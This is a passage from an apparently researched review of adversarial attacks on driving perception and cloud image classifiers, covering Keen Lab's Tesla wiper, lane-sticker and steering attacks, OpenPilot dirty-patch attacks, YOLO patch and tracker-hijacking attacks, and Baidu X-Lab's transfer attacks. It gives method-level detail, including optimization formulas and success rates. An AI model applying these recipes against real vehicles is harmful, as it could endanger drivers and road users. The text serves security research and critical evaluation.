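The researchers thought the APE mistook the shift from reverse to drive for automatic parking, during which it is allowed to steer. The third case is the most dangerous because a sudden turn at high speed leaves a driver little time to react. Checking who sent the message would not help, since it comes from the program that is supposed to send it. Limiting how far the wheels may turn at a given speed might help, but the lab reported no such limit.

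In its summary, Keen Lab wrote that it could control the steering even when the driver had not activated Autopilot. The report supports this claim well for a parked car and for one moving slowly after a change of gear. For a car at normal speed without cruise control, the only evidence is the phrase "by one chance", which may mean that the attack worked once or only now and then.

It is also uncertain how remote this attack was. The published method for getting into the APE starts from the central display, which is on the car's internal network. The report describes no new browser or kernel flaw for reaching the display on the 2018 software, and Tesla had patched the previous year's flaws. Keen Lab had already shown a complete remote attack on older software, so another was plausible, but the gamepad demonstration doesn't prove there was one. The Register's *FYI* (2019) noted that the person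 with the gamepad was sitting in the front seat and that the attack needed a constant connection to the car.

### Measuring the neural networks from inside

Root access also let the team copy the APE's software and take it apart, since it was not encrypted. For research on AI, this was more important than the steering. A program called vision prepared the camera images and ran the neural networks. It was difficult to read, and one of its data structures took up more than 400 megabytes. But to test an attack, the team only needed to know where in memory the image went into a network and where the result came out.

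*Too Good to Be Safe*, a later paper by Jing, Tang and colleagues at Keen Lab and two universities, describes how they found these places for lane recognition on the same car model and software version. The networks ran on an Nvidia graphics processor whose instructions were undocumented, but Nvidia does document the functions that programs call to reserve memory on the processor, copy data to it and start a calculation. The researchers modified the vision program to record these calls.

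Keen Lab's researchers knew that a camera image had 1280 by 960 pixels, but not how many bits the car used for each pixel. They calculated the image size for every bit count from 1 to 32 and watched for copies of those sizes. Only one of the sizes turned up, 2,457,600 bytes, which meant 16 bits per pixel. Images from three front cameras had this size, so the team also had to work out which camera the lane recognition used.

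To find the lane output, the researchers used a file on the APE that described the network. It gave the output as a grid of 640 by 416 numbers of four bytes each, or 1,064,960 bytes. Of the 77 places where the program reserved graphics memory, one reserved exactly this amount. The researchers saved the contents of that memory after each of 75 possible calculations and displayed them as pictures, one of which showed the lanes.

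Now the team could replace the camera's image with their own and see the network's output. Keen Lab had done the same with the network for the automatic wipers, which gave a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the windshield was to be wet. Because the team could read this score instead of only watching the wipers from outside the car, they could tell whether a small change to the image had raised it slightly, long before it was high enough to start the wipers.

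Even with root access, Tencent Keen Security Lab treated the wiper network as a black box, because Tesla had simplified the network's arithmetic to make it faster and some of the layers existed only as compiled code for the graphics processor. The lab's measurements were excellent, but each test on the car took at least a second, so it had to limit the number of tests. Estimating the gradient pixel by pixel for a full camera image would have taken more than 1.2 million tests, or about two weeks, for a single step.

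Later Autopilot computers are harder to study in this way. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe newer versions with encrypted storage. The car also receives the networks' parameters encrypted and decrypts them only inside protected memory. The researchers still got root access by briefly lowering the voltage of a security processor at the right moment during start-up. On the one chip they measured, this worked 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once every six seconds. They had to open the computer and remove parts from the board, and they warned that the window for outside analysis "is closing".

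Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* points out that the protection that hides Tesla's models from competitors also makes it harder for outsiders to recover data after a crash. The hardware Keen Lab used is likely to stay open to researchers because its Nvidia chip has a flaw in its permanent start-up code, which Tesla cannot fix with an update. Katze (2025) presented the flaw in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*.

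An attacker needs this access only to prepare an attack. For its attacks on the wipers and the lane recognition, Keen Lab could use its own car to find an image or a pattern of road markings that misled the network. It could then show this to the cameras of another car with the same software, without hacking that car.

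## Keen Lab's attacks on Tesla's wiper and lane recognition

Keen Lab attacked Tesla's automatic wipers before it turned to lane recognition. The wipers were easier because, according to the lab, their software only checks an image, compares the result with a threshold and sends a command, without tracking other cars or planning a path. The researchers used the same Model S and software version as for the steering attack, and again relied on their root access to the APE, the car's Autopilot computer.

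### How the car detects rain

Traditional automatic wipers use an optical sensor. Raindrops on the windshield reduce the light reflected onto the sensor, and the wipers start when the light falls to a certain level. In software version 2017.50.3, Tesla introduced automatic wipers that use a camera and a neural network instead.

The camera's fisheye lens has a 120-degree view through the windshield. The APE passes the images to a network used only to produce a rain score between 0 and 1. A control program sets the wiper speed based on the score, the driver's sensitivity setting and a few other conditions. The command reaches the wipers through cantx, the program that also sends the steering messages.

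The lab wanted to start the wipers while the windshield was dry. It began with a purely digital attack, replacing the camera's image in the APE's memory just before it reached the network. The researchers gave 0.25 as an example of a score high enough to start the wipers.

### Why estimating the gradient was too slow

The researchers couldn't calculate the gradient, the effect on the score of a small change to each pixel, so they would have had to estimate it. The usual way is to make one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compare the two scores:

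∂*s*/∂*x*ₖ ≈ [*s*(*x* + *h e*ₖ) − *s*(*x* − *h e*ₖ)] / 2*h*

Here *s* is the rain score, *x* is the image, *x*ₖ is the brightness of pixel *k*, and *h* is the size of the change. The term *e*ₖ means that only pixel *k* changes.

The camera image has 1280 × 960 = 1,228,800 pixels, so at two tests per pixel, the full gradient takes 2,457,600 tests. Each test on the car took at least a second, because the researchers had to upload the image and wait for the score. One gradient would have taken at least 28 days, and an attack normally takes many steps, each needing a new gradient. Testing only the brighter version of each pixel would still have taken at least 14 days per gradient.

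The lab nevertheless tried Zeroth Order Optimization, a published attack that estimates gradients in this way. It saves time by working on only some of the pixels at each step, but it still needs a very large number of tests. Tesla's network also calculated with 8-bit whole numbers, which may have been a further obstacle because a slight change to one pixel could be lost in rounding and leave the score unchanged.

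The researchers also tried a transfer attack, which required training a substitute network to give the same scores as Tesla's. But the training also required scores from the car, and each took a second or more to get. Taking larger steps didn't help enough either.

### A swarm of 50 noise patterns

Keen Lab succeeded with particle swarm optimization, which needs no gradient. The method keeps a group of candidate solutions, called particles, and improves them together. Here, each particle was a noise pattern the size of the camera image.

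A particle's next move depends on its current velocity, on the best position it has found so far and on the best position that any particle in the swarm has found. Keen Lab describes the method only in words. The standard formula is

*v* ← *w v* + *c*₁*r*₁(*p* − *x*) + *c*₂*r*₂(*g* − *x*)

*x* ← *x* + *v*

where *x* is now the particle's position, *v* its velocity, *p* its own best position and *g* the swarm's best. The settings *w*, *c*₁ and *c*₂ stay fixed, while *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that the program draws afresh for each move.

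Suppose a particle's noise at one pixel has a value of 200 and a velocity of 10. The particle's own best pattern had 300 at this pixel, and the swarm's best had 500. With *w* = 0.7, *c*₁ = *c*₂ = 1.5, *r*₁ = 0.4 and *r*₂ = 0.6, the new velocity is 7 + 60 + 270 = 337, and the value moves to 537. This slightly overshoots the swarm's best value, which is useful because a better one may lie beyond it.

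The researchers started the swarm with 50 random patterns and kept every noise value below 1,000. If the camera's pixel values filled the whole 16-bit range, the noise would be at most about 1.5% of that range, but the lab doesn't say how much of it they filled. Each round tested all 50 patterns, which took at least 50 seconds. In the time needed to compute one full gradient, the swarm could have completed about 49,000 rounds.

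It needed far fewer. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, the score rose to a high value after "several iterations" and then stayed there. In its published example, the score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although a person could hardly tell the two images apart. When the researchers uploaded the altered image with the automatic wipers switched on, the wipers started and ran very fast.

Fifty particles can explore only a tiny part of a space with 1.2 million dimensions. But the search just needed a pattern that pushed the score over the threshold, not the best possible one, and there were probably a great many such patterns.

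### From the camera image to a television

The digital attack had little practical use because it required root access to the victim's car, and an attacker with root access could presumably command the wipers directly. The lab therefore looked for a physical-world attack that would work on a car nobody had hacked.

An attacker outside the car can't control every pixel, so the researchers first confined the noise to a patch covering part of the image. This lowered the score, but not below the threshold, and they had no good way to reproduce the patch in front of a real camera with the right shape and brightness. They also tried to limit the number of points that had to change, with poor results.

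Fooling the rain detector was harder than earlier physical-world attacks on road signs, which only required altering the sign. Water can appear anywhere on a windshield, so the rain network responds to the whole image. The fisheye lens also made a screen in front of the car look small.

The lab solved this problem by testing each picture on the car itself. An optimization program generated a picture, and a television displayed it in front of the car. The car's camera filmed the screen, the APE calculated a rain score, and the program used the score to choose the next picture. The researchers no longer had to predict how the screen, lens and preprocessing software would change the picture, because every score already reflected those effects.

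The lab still had to choose what kind of image to show. Salt-and-pepper noise, a scatter of black and white pixels, hardly raised the score, in grey or in colour. The lab suspected that the camera's resolution was too low to capture such fine detail. Worley noise worked much better. A program makes it by placing points at random and shading each pixel by its distance from the nearest point, which produces a pattern that looks like cells, stone or water. With this pattern on the television, the wipers behaved as if someone had sprinkled water on the windshield.

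The resemblance to water makes the result harder to interpret. If the rain network responds mainly to texture, as the lab suspected, almost any Worley pattern might start the wipers, and the optimization might have contributed little. The lab could have settled this by showing an unoptimized pattern or an ordinary film on the same screen, but it reports neither test. It also doesn't report the rain score for the television, its distance from the car or the number of trials.

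Tesla objected mostly to the set-up. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with the research, Tesla pointed out that the television stood directly in front of the windshield and called this "not a real-world situation that drivers would face". It added that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta and that drivers could control the wipers by hand. The lab had suggested that an attacker could use a roadside screen or one in the rear window of a taxi, where Chinese taxis often show advertisements. It did not report testing either, and a screen at that distance would fill much less of the image.

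Wipers that start on dry glass are mostly a nuisance. Stopping them in heavy rain would be more dangerous, but the lab didn't try that. It would probably also be harder, because a screen that adds a pattern to one part of the image can't remove the raindrops from the rest.

### Trying to erase a lane

Lane recognition uses the front cameras and a much larger network, which performs many tasks at once. For the lanes, it produces a grid of 640 by 416 values that show where the lines are. Other programs then join the points into lines, discard false detections and add the lines to a map of the car's surroundings, which the car updates as it drives. The controller uses this map to decide where to go. Keen Lab did not analyse the controller in detail because it reasoned that anyone who can deceive the cameras can change the car's path.

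The researchers first tried to make a real line disappear. Most pixels in a road image have little effect on lane recognition, so the researchers concentrated on the line and the strip around it. To find the right pixels, they had to match the network's output to the camera image. They added 48 empty rows at the top of the output and 16 at the bottom to make it 640 by 480, then doubled both dimensions to get 1280 by 960.

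Strong digital noise added to the left lane line in an image made the line vanish from the output, while weaker noise barely changed the output. The researchers found that patches around the line could also make it vanish, and they copied this arrangement on a real road. The car's central display then showed only the right line.

But even the smallest change that worked used patches so conspicuous that the lab thought a driver would certainly notice them. The lab concluded that the lane recognition had "good robustness" and that an attacker would struggle to use inconspicuous markings to disable it in a moving car. It suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken or partly hidden lines.

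This conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because a failed search shows only that one method didn't find an attack. But the explanation is plausible, and it gave the researchers their next idea. A network that recognizes a line from a few worn fragments might also recognize one where there are only fragments and no line.

### Three marks that the car took for a lane

The researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the network identified them as a lane line with high confidence. They then stuck small stickers on the ground at an intersection and drove towards it using Autosteer, the function that keeps the car in its lane.

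As the car approached the intersection, there was a real lane line on its right. The APE treated the stickers as a continuation of this line, which led the car to the left. By the middle of the intersection, the car had reached the left-hand line of the lane it should have entered. The software then treated that line as the one on the car's right, so the car drove into the oncoming lane.

Like the television attack, this one required no root access to the target car, because an attacker who knows which marks the network accepts needs only stickers.

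The lab traced the failure to a missing check. The car could have ignored the lane suggested by the stickers if it had recognized that the lane led to the wrong side of the road. No other sensor's data seems to have conflicted with the camera's. The lab's diagnosis is convincing regardless of how often the attack works.

The evidence for the attack is limited. Tencent Keen Security Lab describes one intersection and gives no number of attempts, success rate or speed. It also doesn't say how the car behaved there without the stickers, which matters because a lane-keeping system might go wrong by itself where there is a gap in the lane lines. The test shows that the attack can work, but not how often, or whether it would work at a different intersection.

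### Tesla's and Musk's responses

Tesla didn't dispute the result but replied that the sticker attack was not a real-world concern because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time" and should always be ready to do so. A spokesperson made the same argument to Forbes but said that Tesla had fixed the flaw behind the steering attack, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. Tesla didn't mention any change to the wiper or lane networks in these replies.

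Whether the driver can handle it depends on the time available. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses 2.5 seconds as a driver's average reaction time to a road hazard. At 45 km/h, a car covers about 31 metres in that time, which is more than the width of many intersections. But an attentive driver entering an intersection may already be prepared to steer. Keen Lab doesn't report how long its test driver would have had, so its experiment doesn't show whether a driver could react in time.

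The report did not qualify for a payment from Tesla's bug bounty programme, but Tesla said it had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill" and that it looked forward to more from the group, as InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reported. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also praised the lab publicly. Tesla could consistently admire the technical work and still consider such an attack unlikely to happen.

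### "Too Good to Be Safe"

Keen Lab's researchers and their university colleagues developed the fake-lane attack further in *Too Good to Be Safe*, a peer-reviewed paper for the 2021 USENIX Security Symposium. Its eight authors include Wu Shi of the original Keen Team and two of the researchers who had explained the first remote attack on a Tesla.

The title refers to the weakness that the 2019 experiments had revealed. Tesla's detector was so good at finding faint lines that it also detected fake ones an attacker had created. Any lane detector faces a trade-off, because requiring clear evidence makes it miss worn or dirty lines, while accepting weak evidence makes it sometimes report lines that aren't there.

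In 2019 the lab did not explain how it had chosen the size and position of the squares. Jing and colleagues searched for the most effective marks in the camera image, then worked out where to put the corresponding marks on the road. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, lists this method as "Adversarial Markings". It describes the marks as a set of adjustable parameters, which the researchers optimized using their access to the car's camera input and lane output.

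Describing the marks by parameters also greatly reduces the number of slow tests needed. If five numbers specify a mark's position, length, width and angle, an attacker can estimate how each number affects the result with ten tests instead of 2.5 million. The researchers can also exclude any mark that a person couldn't easily make from tape or paint.

The new paper has the same important limit as the earlier test. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) says the stickers misled the Model S on a road without its original lane line. It also cites another group that misled a Model S by projecting fake lane lines from a drone at night. That result makes it less likely that Keen Lab's result at the intersection was a fluke, but it doesn't show that a few stickers can mislead the car when real lane lines are present.

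### Dirty patches on roads with lane lines

Sato and colleagues criticized the test by Tencent's Keen Lab because it fooled a lane-centering system where there were no lane lines, and such systems are meant for roads that have them. They took on the harder task of pushing a car out of a properly marked lane before the driver could react.

They attacked OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a dashcam. It was the only open-source system of its kind on the market, so they could run a white-box attack and calculate the gradients that Keen Lab couldn't. They designed a sheet that looks like a dirty road repair. It contains only shades of grey, and the dirt has to be darker than the lane lines. Where the sheet covers a real line, the attacker redraws the line on top.

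Fooling the system in a single camera frame barely moves the car. On the cars the researchers considered, the steering angle can change by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second, or 1.25° before the next frame. At about 72 km/h, this moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to fool the system in many consecutive frames, even though the camera's view of it changes as soon as the car begins to turn.

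Sato and colleagues solved this by simulating the car's movement while they designed the patch. They converted each recorded frame into a view from above, added the patch, and calculated where the car would go next. They then shifted and rotated the view to match and converted it back to the camera's perspective. This gave them a realistic sequence of frames without a new test drive for every version of the patch.

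They also needed a quantity to maximize. The steering angle was unsuitable because the program that calculates it includes steps for which there is no usable gradient. They chose the slope of the path that the car plans to follow instead:

*f* = Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(*d*)

In this formula, ρₜ is the planned path in frame *t*, and ρₜ′(*d*) is its slope at point *d*. Increasing *f* bends the path left, and decreasing *f* bends the path right. The researchers penalized bright patterns to keep the dirt inconspicuous.

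They tested the patch on 40 short recordings of real drives, half from highways and half from local roads, and tried to push the car to each side. An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds. The patch succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of the 80 cases, depending on how inconspicuous it had to be, and pushed the car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average. Tesla's argument about the driver would hardly apply to an attack that fast. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% said they would take over before even the most visible version of the patch took effect.

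For comparison, the researchers tried to mislead OpenPilot by drawing one straight white line in the same area. This was a stronger version of Keen Lab's sticker attack because they tested lines between every combination of start and end points on a 20-centimetre grid and kept the most effective one.

| Length of the area | Dirty patch succeeded | Drawn line succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 3% |
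| 18 m | 83% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 54% |

Keen Lab's marks covered less than 5 metres. If Tesla's software behaved like OpenPilot, marks that short would rarely have worked beside real lane lines. That is a big assumption, since the two systems used different neural networks, but the comparison suggests that the absence of real lane lines was an important reason the attack worked.

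Sato and colleagues report far more trials than Keen Lab did, but they never drove a real car over a real patch. They tested each stage of the attack separately. A printed patch on a road at 1:12 scale bent OpenPilot's planned path, and the steering angle differed from the intended one by only 4.7%. The patch worked under 12 lighting conditions. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

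For the test on a real car, the researchers fed the lane data from the simulated attack directly into OpenPilot on a Toyota Camry driving at about 45 km/h. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The Camry's collision warning sounded in five of the runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic brakes never engaged. This is good evidence that the car's other safety functions would not have prevented a crash, but the test did not show how often a patch on a real road would produce the same lane data.

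### Testing the detector or the drive

Keen Lab judged most of its lane attacks by whether a line appeared in the network's output. Only the intersection test showed how the car responded. Sato and Chen found that these two measures can give very different results. They used drawn lines to attack four published lane detectors. They first measured accuracy, roughly the share of lane-line points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the right position. They then connected each detector to OpenPilot's steering software and simulated 40 cases from highway drives. An attack succeeded if it moved the car sideways by more than 0.735 metres within 2.5 seconds, enough to touch the line of a typical highway lane.

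| Detector | Accuracy with a drawn line | Attacks that moved the car far enough |
|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 78% | 95% |
| SCNN | 72% | 70% |
| PolyLaneNet | 68% | 48% |
| UltraFast | 58% | 93% |

LaneATT had the best accuracy under attack, but a car using it was the easiest to steer off course. This is partly because accuracy counts all points equally, while steering depends most on those just ahead of the car. A detector can also lose accuracy by placing both lines too far to one side and still keep the car parallel to the road. Of the four detectors, SCNN is the closest to Tesla's 2018 network because both decide for each pixel whether it belongs to a lane line.

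These success rates are much higher than those for short drawn lines on OpenPilot's own detector. The lines could extend over an area 36 metres long, and the detectors were research models that had trouble even without an attack. With SCNN, the simulated car strayed too far from the human driver's path in 30% of the undisturbed cases. The results show that drawn lines can be dangerous on marked roads, but not that Tesla's car would have reacted the same way.

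One of Sato and Chen's results also bears on Keen Lab's claim that the lane recognition was robust. Lines designed specifically against PolyLaneNet succeeded in 48% of cases, while lines designed against LaneATT succeeded on PolyLaneNet in 90%. PolyLaneNet was therefore more vulnerable than the direct attack suggested, because the search had often failed to find lines that worked. Keen Lab's search for an inconspicuous way to erase a lane on the Tesla may have failed for the same reason.

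### Defences and Tesla's later software

Sato and colleagues tried to stop the dirty patch with five methods that alter the camera image before it reaches the network, such as compressing it, blurring it or adding random noise. Some settings blocked many of the attacks but also made OpenPilot leave its lane on normal roads. With settings that preserved normal driving in every case, 99% to 100% of the attacks still worked.

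A stored map may be a better defence because stickers can't change it. The car could compare the lines it detects with those on the map, and a map that included the direction of traffic would supply the check that Keen Lab found missing at the intersection. This comparison would also cause false alarms when the car misjudged its position or when road workers had moved the lines. In 2020, Sato and colleagues noted that Tesla rejected detailed maps for Autopilot as impossible to scale. *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company said in October 2026 it was building its own. The maps are meant to correct problems with things such as speed limits and parking, so they won't necessarily protect against false lane lines.

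Keen Lab tested Tesla software from early 2018, so its results do not describe the software in Tesla's cars today. By August 2026, Tesla had reached version 14.3.7 of Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver-assistance software, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*. One driver reported that, with this version switched on, the car did not stop for a train at a railroad crossing and almost hit it. The newer software evidently still makes serious mistakes, but neither that incident nor the tests on the 2018 version show whether it would follow a few stickers across an intersection.

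## Baidu X-Lab's attacks on driving perception and cloud image services

Keen Lab had to break into a Tesla before it could measure the car's neural networks. Baidu's X-Lab avoided this step in its driving research by attacking models that anyone could download and inspect. It also carried out black-box attacks on the image recognition services that Amazon, Google and other companies sold over the internet.

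### Hiding objects from a detector

In December 2018, the lab presented *Perception Deception* (Zhong and Jia, 2018) at the security conference Black Hat Europe. One of the presenters, Weilin Xu, had also worked on the Qihoo 360 paper about bugs in AI frameworks. The team targeted YOLOv3, a popular object detector. A detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it, which is closer to what a car needs than a classifier's single answer for the whole picture. Zhong, Jia and colleagues stated in their slides that they were not targeting any commercial driving system.

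YOLOv3 scales each picture to 416 by 416 pixels and lays three grids over it, with 13, 26 and 52 cells to a side. Each cell proposes three boxes, which makes

3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647

boxes for every picture. Each box comes with 85 numbers. Four give its position and size, one gives the likelihood that it contains an object, and the other 80 give the likelihood of each kind of object the network knows, such as a car or a stop sign. The software then discards all but the most convincing boxes.

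X-Lab wanted to hide real objects from the detector and to make it report objects that weren't there. Hiding an object is probably harder, because the attacker has to lower the score of every box that might detect it. To create a fake stop sign, for example, a single box with a high score is enough.

The researchers began with digital attacks that changed pixels all over the picture, including the sky and the trees. An attacker can't change the sky in the real world, so the researchers then confined the changes to a patch that someone could print and stick on an object. This made the attack more realistic but weaker.

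Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a camera distorts the printed colours further. The researchers printed a palette of 32 by 21 colours on an office printer and photographed it with an iPhone X to see which ones survived. They then added a penalty, which other researchers had invented for printed glasses that fool face recognition:

NPS = Σ over pixels *q* of ( Π over printable colours *p* of |*q* − *p*| )

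For each pixel, the formula multiplies the distances between the pixel's colour *q* and every printable colour. If *q* matches a printable colour, the product is zero. Keeping the sum of these products small therefore pushes the patch towards colours that the printer can produce.

From far away, the patch covers only a few pixels in the camera image and its fine details blur together. From the side, it looks narrower and slanted. To make the patch work from many viewpoints, the researchers changed its perspective at random in every round of the optimization. This also helped if someone stuck the patch on slightly crooked. They penalized differences between neighbouring pixels to produce larger areas of similar colour, which are easier to see from a distance. They had no comparable remedy for changing light and recommended a stable environment.

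The talk ended with a demonstration, but the slides give no success rate, distance or number of trials. Zhong and colleagues concluded that physical attacks on object detectors are possible "with careful setup" when the attacker knows the model. The demonstration could support this modest claim even if the patch failed most of the time.

Zhong was also the corresponding author of *Building Towards "Invisible Cloak"*, which does give figures. In it, Yang, Xiong and colleagues tried to hide people from Tiny YOLO, a smaller and faster detector of the same family. They simulated 63 slight rotations of a sticker, up to three degrees in each direction, and looked for a pattern that worked for all of them. The table shows how often the detector still found the person.

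| Test | Person still detected |
|---|---|
| No sticker, or a plain white one | 100% |
| Separate digital pattern for each of 50 photographs | 0% |
| One sticker designed without rotations, digitally pasted onto the person | 80% |
| One sticker designed with rotations, digitally pasted onto the person | 0% |
| The same sticker pasted beside the person | 10% |
| The same sticker pasted into 318 varied photographs | 55% |
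| The same sticker on a laptop screen that the person held | 28% |

Including rotations of only three degrees in the optimization made a large difference, even in digital tests where nobody rotated the sticker. The variety probably stopped the optimization from relying on details of a single picture. The last row is the only physical test, and it used a laptop screen, which reproduces colours much better than a printer. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that printing would lose a lot and left a better printed version for later.

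Other researchers had more success with printed images. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that made YOLOv2, an earlier version of the detector, miss a stop sign in over 85% of the frames of a laboratory video. But in later tests of patches against YOLO, Saukh and colleagues at Graz University of Technology found that the effect varied notably with the patch's size, position, rotation, brightness and hue.

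### Sending the tracker the wrong way

Fooling the detector in even 85% of frames may not affect a car, because its software doesn't usually act on a single frame. A tracker links detected objects from one frame to the next and estimates where each is heading. The planning software uses these paths to avoid collisions. X-Lab and researchers from two American universities developed an attack on the tracker, first published in 2019 (Jia, Lu and colleagues, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*). Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020) presented the final version at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

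The tracker they attacked estimates each object's position and velocity with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a new measurement. For every frame, it predicts where the object should be and looks for a detected box that overlaps the prediction. It measures the overlap as "intersection over union", the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The result is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

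Two settings protect the tracker from the detector's mistakes. A new object has to appear in *H* frames before the tracker accepts it, and the tracker keeps a missing object for *R* frames before deleting it. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for *H* and 2 seconds for *R*, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

An attacker who fools only the detector therefore has to hide a car for 60 frames in a row. If the attack fails in one frame, the tracker finds the car again and the count restarts. The researchers concluded that such an attack needs a success rate above 59/60, or 98.3%, which no published attack had approached.

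If each frame were independent, even an attack that works in 98.3% of frames would succeed in 60 frames in a row only about 36% of the time. An attack that works in 85% of frames would do so about once in 17,000 attempts. In practice, successive frames from a moving car look much alike, so successes tend to come in runs, which helps the attacker.

Jia and colleagues got around the problem by giving the tracker a false box instead of no box. Suppose the victim's car is following a car whose box in the image is 100 pixels wide, and the tracker accepts any overlap above 0.3.

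1. Before the attack, the detected box and the predicted box agree.
2. In the next frame, a patch on the back of the car in front hides the real box and creates a fake one 50 pixels to the side. The two positions share 50 pixels of width and cover 150 in total, so the overlap is 50/150 = 0.33. The tracker accepts the fake box as the same car and concludes that the car is moving sideways fast.
3. The attack stops and the detector finds the real car again. If the tracker fully believed the fake box, it now expects the car another 50 pixels further over, which is 100 pixels from the real one. The two boxes no longer overlap, so the tracker treats the real car as a new object.
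4. With *H* = 6, the tracker ignores the real car for 0.2 seconds. With *R* = 60, the false track can continue for 2 seconds.

A Kalman filter only partly believes each new box, so one frame is often not enough. The attacker wants to move the box as far as possible without losing the match:

maximize *M*(*d* + δ, *τ*) subject to *M*(*d* + δ, *τ*) ≤ *m* and IoU(*d* + δ, patch) ≥ γ

Here *d* is the real box, δ the shift, *τ* the existing track and *M* the mismatch between the shifted box and the track. *m* is the largest mismatch the tracker accepts. The last condition keeps the fake box close to the patch, where the attacker has the most influence on the detector. After fixing the position, the attacker optimizes the patch's pixels to suppress the real box and create the fake one.

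The researchers sampled 100 clips from a public collection of driving videos and chose 20 that suited the attack. In ten, they tried to move a parked car's track into the road, and in the other ten, they tried to move the track of a car ahead out of the way. The attack needed two or three consecutive frames on average. It succeeded almost every time with three frames, and 50% or 30% of the time with one, depending on how much weight the tracker gave new detections.

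For comparison, the paper on X-Lab's second driving attack reproduced the first, from *Perception Deception*, which only hides objects. The first attack succeeded in at most about 25% of cases until it had fooled the detector for *R* frames. This is the best measurement of how well that attack works.

The size of the advantage depends on *R*, however. Jia and colleagues note that real systems tend to use lower values than recommended, and they also tested *R* = 5. An attacker then has to hide the car for only five frames. If the attack had an independent 85% chance of success in each frame, it would manage this 44% of the time. Lowering *R* makes objects easier to hide but shortens the time a false track lasts.

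The parked-car scenario is also the more worrying of the two. A phantom car that drifts into the lane for up to two seconds could well make a self-driving car brake hard. In the other scenario, the tracker loses the car ahead, which the researchers warn could cause a crash. But the tracker picks up the real car again after 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 72 km/h travels only 4 metres, so the attacker would probably have to repeat the attack or time it very well.

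They tested all of this on recorded video, by changing the pixels in the patch area. The program calculated a pattern for each attacked frame, first to create the false box and then only to hide the real one. A printed patch has one pattern, and an attacker can't make it work for exactly three frames and then stop. A screen on the back of a car might do this, but the paper reports no such test. Jia and colleagues expected known methods for making patches robust to work in the physical world, and left this for later work.

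The attack also exploits one method of matching boxes to tracks, which was a sensible target because two real driving systems used it, including Baidu's own Apollo. But Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *F&F Attack* that attacks on the matching step may need a separate design for each tracker and therefore generalize poorly.

### Copying a cloud classifier

A customer of a cloud image service uploads a picture and receives labels with scores, such as "cat, 0.99". The service may first resize, crop or blur the picture, which can destroy a pattern an attacker has calculated. The customer pays for each query. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Hao, 2020), a talk at Black Hat Asia, cited an earlier black-box attack that took 104,342 queries per image on average.

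A transfer attack avoids this problem but requires a freely available model that does the same job as the target. Such models are common for everyday objects but rare for pornography or violence, which cloud services also detect. X-Lab therefore built the missing model itself with few resources. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (Goodman, 2020) describes the method.

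The researchers started with ResNet-152, a public network already trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object. They sent the pictures they planned to attack to the cloud service and recorded its answers. They then kept the layers that extract features, such as edges, eyes and noses, and retrained only the last layer to reproduce those answers. To make this easier, they reduced the task to deciding whether a picture showed a cat. They could then attack this substitute network as a white box.

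Ordinarily an attacker would now change the picture until the substitute gave the wrong answer. But the substitute's last layer is only a rough copy, and an example that just crosses its boundary may not cross the boundary of the real service. X-Lab therefore also tried to disrupt the features. In slightly simplified form, its program maximized

*L*(*x*′) = [ max over *i* ≠ *t* of *Z*ᵢ(*x*′) − *Z*ₜ(*x*′) ] + β ‖*F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*)‖₂

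where *x* is the original picture and *x*′ the altered one. *Z*ₜ is the substitute's score for the right answer and *Z*ᵢ its score for another answer, so the first part grows as the wrong answer wins. *F* is the output of the last feature layer, and the second part grows as the features of the two pictures move apart. The weight β was 0.1. The reasoning is that many companies build their classifiers on the same few public networks, so a picture that scrambles the features of one should scramble them in others too.

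The lab tried this on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, an American image recognition company, using 100 pictures of cats. An attack counted as a success if the service's top label was no longer "cat". Goodman gives the success rate as over 90% in one place and almost 90% in another, with only two queries per picture. Adding the feature term worked better than attacking the substitute's answer alone.

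Hao compared this with an attack on several public networks at once, which needs no substitute. That attack succeeded less than half the time on Amazon, Google and Clarifai. The comparison favours X-Lab's method, but the two attacks may not have altered the pictures equally. The lab accepted any picture with a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels, which allows a typical change of about 25 of the 256 brightness levels, enough for many people to notice. The pictures from the attack on several networks had ratios of about 27 to 42 decibels, which correspond to typical changes of 12 to 2 levels.

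### Noise, rotation and a second picture

Some of the services failed without any such calculation. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, altered the same kind of cat pictures with a few lines of OpenCV code. They added random noise, rotated the picture by 45 to 180 degrees, or removed its colours. They also tried "image fusion", which blends the picture with another one:

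*x*′ = α*x* + (1 − α)*B*

where *B* is a background picture and α is the share of the original that remains. The table gives their results by provider.

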